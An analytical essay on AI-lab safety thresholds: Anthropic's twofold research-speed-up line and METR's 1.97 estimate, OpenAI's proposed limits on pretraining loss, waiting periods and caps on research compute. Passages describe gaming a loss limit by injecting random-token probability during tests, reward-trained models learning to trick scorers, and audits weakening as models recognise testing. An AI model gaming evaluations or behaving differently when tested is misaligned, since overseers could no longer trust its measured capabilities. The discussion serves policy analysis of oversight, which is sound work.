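| Baseline | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | The pace of 2024 |
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times |
| Metric | Overall progress in capabilities | Time to produce a new generation of models |
| Averaging window | An observed or expected pace, against a "sustained" earlier one | Several months |
| Cause | Plausibly AI | The model itself |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI |

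A threshold on speed addresses an objection METR raised in May, that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it, because the threshold applies regardless of how much of the work people still do.

"Twice as fast" means twice as many doublings a year. Anthropic's policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year. If that is the baseline, twice the pace is 81-fold growth a year, not 18-fold.

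The averaging window has to be long enough to exclude flukes. In April, Claude Mythos Preview alone could make Anthropic's progress look more than four times as fast as before. OpenAI's window of several months protects against this error but adds a long delay. At five times the 2024 pace, three months of confirmation would allow 15 months' worth of 2024 progress, or about three generations of models. OpenAI's framework calls this part of the threshold a lagging indicator, and it seems unlikely to give much warning.

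### The dispute over Anthropic's line

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The argument therefore relied more on the speed of research. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

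In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from them. On 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

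That same week, Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already met it. The warning may support Cotra's conclusion without any new measurement, since the threshold covers a pace that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. But "may" is weaker than "expect", and companies list possible bad events in these documents partly to avoid being sued for leaving them out.

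If we treat METR's estimate of 1.9, with its interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true speed-up is above two. The data are too noisy to settle a dispute over whether the speed-up has crossed a line at exactly two. A company that acts only on proof of a crossing would wait, while one that acts when it can't rule out a crossing would have acted in August at the latest.

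The two sides may also be using different baselines. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The July threshold compares today's pace with an earlier one. Suppose progress is 2 times as fast as before and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, which is about what METR's judgment implies. AI then makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Anthropic would be over the line by the policy's comparison but clearly under it by the comparison with progress without AI.

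### Choosing the baseline

A fixed threshold at a 40-hour time horizon invites the question of why it isn't 30 or 60. A threshold at twice the old pace seems to avoid this, because the company's own past supplies the number. But somebody still has to choose which part of the past:

| Baseline | Current speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 (METR's main estimate) | 1.9 |
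| The same, if AI was already adding 10% to the pace | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, as it calculated in April | 1.8 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers before April 2024 | about 2.7 |

The third row divides the recent trend on METR's chart, about 29 index points a year by dprkay's reading, by the 15.7 points a year that Anthropic measured in April. This ratio is rough because the index covered fewer models in April. The last row multiplies 1.4 by the 90% acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, and mixes two versions of the index. Even so, the results range from well below the line to well above it, and every row uses a defensible baseline.

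On Anthropic's index, a pace of 29 points a year is at least twice the baseline only if the baseline is 14.5 or less. Anthropic's April estimate of its earlier pace is about one point above that, so a small downward revision could move the company across the red line.

The word "fastest" in Anthropic's threshold excludes comparisons with slow years, which would be the most alarming. "Sustained" excludes brief spurts, but leaves open how long a spurt has to last before it counts. The hardest part to apply is the date when AI began to contribute much. If engineers were already getting useful help from AI in 2025, the baseline already includes some of the speed-up, so the alarm comes late.

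Fixing the baseline in the past is still better than letting it move. Suppose a company promises to act when its pace of progress is twice that of the previous year, and its pace then rises by 50% every year. After four years the company is progressing five times as fast as at the start, but it has never crossed its line.

The choice of scale matters as much as the choice of dates. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. As Lewis describes, "twice as fast" has no single meaning without a scale of equal steps, and here a company's legal and commercial interests depend on which meaning is used. The parties could agree in advance on one index and one version of the formula, so that any dispute would at least be about a number everybody can calculate.

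So a rate threshold moves most of the arbitrariness into the baseline and the scale, but it is easier to interpret. Nobody knows what a 40-hour time horizon means for safety, but doubling the pace halves every margin and warning time that a company planned at the old pace, wherever the dangerous level turns out to be. If Anthropic needs ten months between an alarm and the danger and set its lines to allow for that, it would have only five after the pace doubled.

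### The cause and the judge

This advantage does not depend on what caused the acceleration. If a new training method doubled the pace with no help from AI, everyone would have just as little time to respond. Anthropic's threshold does include a cause, which matters because an acceleration that comes from AI may compound, while one that comes from a single discovery probably won't. A threshold meant to catch the start of a feedback loop therefore needs to include the cause, but one meant to protect response times would work better without it.

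Outsiders are also least able to check the cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the staff had no consensus on AI's share. If the policy had required proof that AI was responsible, Anthropic could probably have disputed the point for years. "Plausibly" sets a much lower standard, and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration easily meets it.

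Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own line, using data that it mostly keeps private. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could disclose that it considered some of the redacted evidence important, but not what that evidence was. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

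### What a crossing requires

The practical stakes are smaller than they seem from the argument. Crossing Anthropic's research threshold triggers monitoring, alignment checks and, for some risk reports, outside review, but it does not require the company to slow down. Anthropic has separately promised to delay, but that promise depends on how far ahead it is and on what competitors do.

Anthropic has already done part of this voluntarily, by giving METR access to the private report. An official crossing would make that access mandatory. This would be useful because Anthropic could decline individual requests during the assessment, and a company with that option may use it when the answer is embarrassing. But declaring that the line has been crossed is unlikely to change the pace of progress.

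OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at its Critical threshold until it has adequate safeguards, but that threshold is a fivefold speed-up. Anthropic's line gives an earlier warning but requires a milder response. A framework could easily contain both, with outside review at a twofold speed-up and a halt at a fivefold one.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

In an essay on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that all developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

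OpenAI has a recent reason to want rival labs to pause when it does. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Pachocki gives a range of losses but not a limit. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit meant to keep developers out of that range until they are ready would presumably have to be slightly above it.

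The proposal combines a red line with a trend because the line is on a scale that companies measure constantly. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes a little under five months at the pace that Cotra and Denain found for OpenAI's models since February, compared with almost three years at the pace of 2022 to 2025. Developers can also usually predict the loss of a large training run from smaller ones, so they could foresee a crossing before starting the run, which no test of finished models allows.

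A loss limit also accounts for better algorithms. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations gets weaker every year as developers learn to do more with each operation, while a loss of 0.70 stays the same however little compute a developer needs to reach it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this argument for preferring perplexity to compute in the reactions that Mowshowitz collected. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and create limits around.

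Nobody can tell from loss alone where the danger starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is a fair objection to treating 0.70 as a scientific boundary. It is a weaker objection to using 0.70 as a place to stop, since a limit that everybody observes can be useful even if its exact position is partly arbitrary.

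### Tokens and tampering

A shared limit has to mean the same thing for every company. On the day of the proposal, Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token without making its models any better. If Anthropic used 20% more tokens per word and both companies had to stop at a loss of 0.70 per token, Anthropic would have to stop with a model that predicts text only as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.84. At its recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.84 about 11 months before it reached 0.70.

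Several OpenAI employees answered that Pachocki wasn't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the arithmetic is simple. Davidmanheim replied that a good-faith proposal for a common rule shouldn't leave the other side to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

If the losses use natural logarithms, Pachocki's range also contains a perplexity of exactly 2, at a loss of 0.693. A model at that point is on average as uncertain about the next token as someone calling a coin toss. A perplexity limit of 2 would be easy to remember, but the round number applies only to OpenAI's tokens. A fair limit would have to be converted for each company or measured as loss per character, which would make it harder to remember.

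Gaming is harder to fix. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity while hardly hurting the abilities that matter. A crude way is to have the model put 5% of its probability on random tokens during the test and switch this off afterwards. That adds about 0.05 to the loss, so a model that should score 0.66 would score 0.71 and stay on the permitted side of the line. Testing the model that the company actually uses would catch this trick, but subtler ones are possible. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised a similar worry, that developers can shift the number by how they set up training or format the test.

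Davidmanheim thinks the loss of a pretrained model is still harder to game than most other plausible metrics. That is probably true of honest developers under mild pressure, but it is much less reassuring when a limit could cost a company months of sales and each company scores itself on private code. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of the two OpenAI essays names an outside verifier.

### Kaplan's reply

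Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that a limit on loss alone would miss progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 index points higher. At 15.7 points a year, that difference equals about 17 months of progress, which a limit on loss would have allowed.

Kaplan also expects that if a limit keeps developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting high scores, which can teach it to trick the scorer, whereas pretraining only teaches it to predict text.

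Some evidence suggests that developers would behave this way. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and almost all of the company's progress in that period came from reasoning models and other later training. OpenAI had not agreed to any limit at the time, but the result was roughly what Kaplan predicts for a company that has agreed to one.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes, drawing on Anthropic's reply, that developers could also use the delay to find better ways to train models. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a company that spent the year at the limit can start its next run with six times the effective compute on the same chips. The limit would then turn a year of steady progress into a jump. Stein-Perlman adds that China might steal the accumulated methods, which would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

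Stein-Perlman also objects to the milestone, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts that anybody will find out soon. Pachocki himself expects today's methods of auditing models to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested. A milestone that nobody can reach would make the first limit permanent, and companies that had agreed to a temporary stop would be tempted to declare a weaker one good enough.

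Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes several measures:

- the overall capability of models;
- their ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research.

Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and other developers. Kaplan also wants both evaluators inside the companies and independent testers. He thinks scrutiny from regulators might discourage gaming.

Pachocki had already written "perplexity and other measurements", so the two chief scientists' positions are closer than their exchange suggests. The measures on Kaplan's list track the danger more directly, because a model's ability to evade monitoring makes it hard to control, while its loss is only indirect evidence of danger. The quantities on his list are also harder to measure. For example, Anthropic and METR could not determine whether the third, the speed-up, is above or below two.

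Developers who use several measures also need a rule for combining them. Suppose each of three measures gives a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real danger 20% of the time, independently of the others. If an alarm from any one measure is enough to stop development, the false alarm rate rises to 27% and the share of real dangers missed falls below 1%. If development stops only when all three give an alarm, the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, but developers miss about half of the real dangers. Companies could therefore agree on every measure and still disagree widely about how to combine them.

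### Waiting periods

Some proposals target the speed of the feedback loop instead of levels. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one.

The wait gives people time to examine a model before it has successors. METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 78 days, so it would have fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

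As a brake, the wait is weaker than it sounds, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company needs four months to build its next model, and each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. This table gives the month in which it finishes later models:

| Model | No wait | Three-month wait | All research stops during each wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 9.8 | 11.0 | 15.8 |
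| 6th | 14.8 | 17.5 | 29.8 |
| 10th | 17.9 | 22.4 | 44.9 |

With the wait, the sixth model arrives less than three months late, even though the company has waited after each of the first five. The effect grows as the models come faster. Without a wait, the formula gives infinitely many models by month 20, and the wait prevents this. So the rule slows an ordinary acceleration only a little and an explosive one much more, which is arguably what a waiting period should do.

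The rule still needs a fixed line, because someone has to define "much stronger". A company could release many slightly stronger models and never trigger the wait. "Helps build" is also vague. A new model might write training code, generate data for its successor or just answer a researcher's questions, and outsiders wouldn't see any of it.

### Limits on research compute

Stein-Perlman regards waiting periods as the second-best way to slow progress, after limits on computing power. He argues that restricting which models a company may create is a mistake because the research behind them continues. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a limit on research could work. (Romeo Dean also co-wrote the AI Futures forecast of November.)

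Each company would log every use of its chips, with details such as who started the job and which model and data it used. The company would then use both AI and people to sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Readers could judge whether the sorting was honest from descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the company didn't classify as capabilities research.

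In their example, a limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, a 3.3-fold reduction, and much of the freed compute goes to serving customers. Cotra's argument assumes that AI has raised progress from three doublings a year to six. Under its assumptions, slower experiments alone would reduce progress to 3.75 doublings a year. But the AIs doing research run on the same chips. If their labour also fell 3.3-fold, progress would drop to 2.5 doublings a year, below the rate of three before AI helped.

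The slowdown would not last if the limit applied only to the share of compute used for capabilities research. A company whose total compute triples every year would have as much for that research after 13 months as it had before the cut. Regulators would have to keep lowering the share or limit the amount instead.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit that a precise definition is hard. They think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, for instance by using outside compute or mislabelling research. With stronger auditing, they hope to limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company allowed 20% could be using 26%, almost a third more than its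 limit.

The same logs could help enforce a waiting period, since they would record which model launched each research job. An auditor could search for jobs that a new model had started too early. Companies are also more likely to accept a wait than a cut in research compute, because a wait slows them down less. In the example, over six generations of models, a company that waits falls less than three months behind a rival that doesn't, while one that cuts its research compute to a third could fall that far behind within a year.
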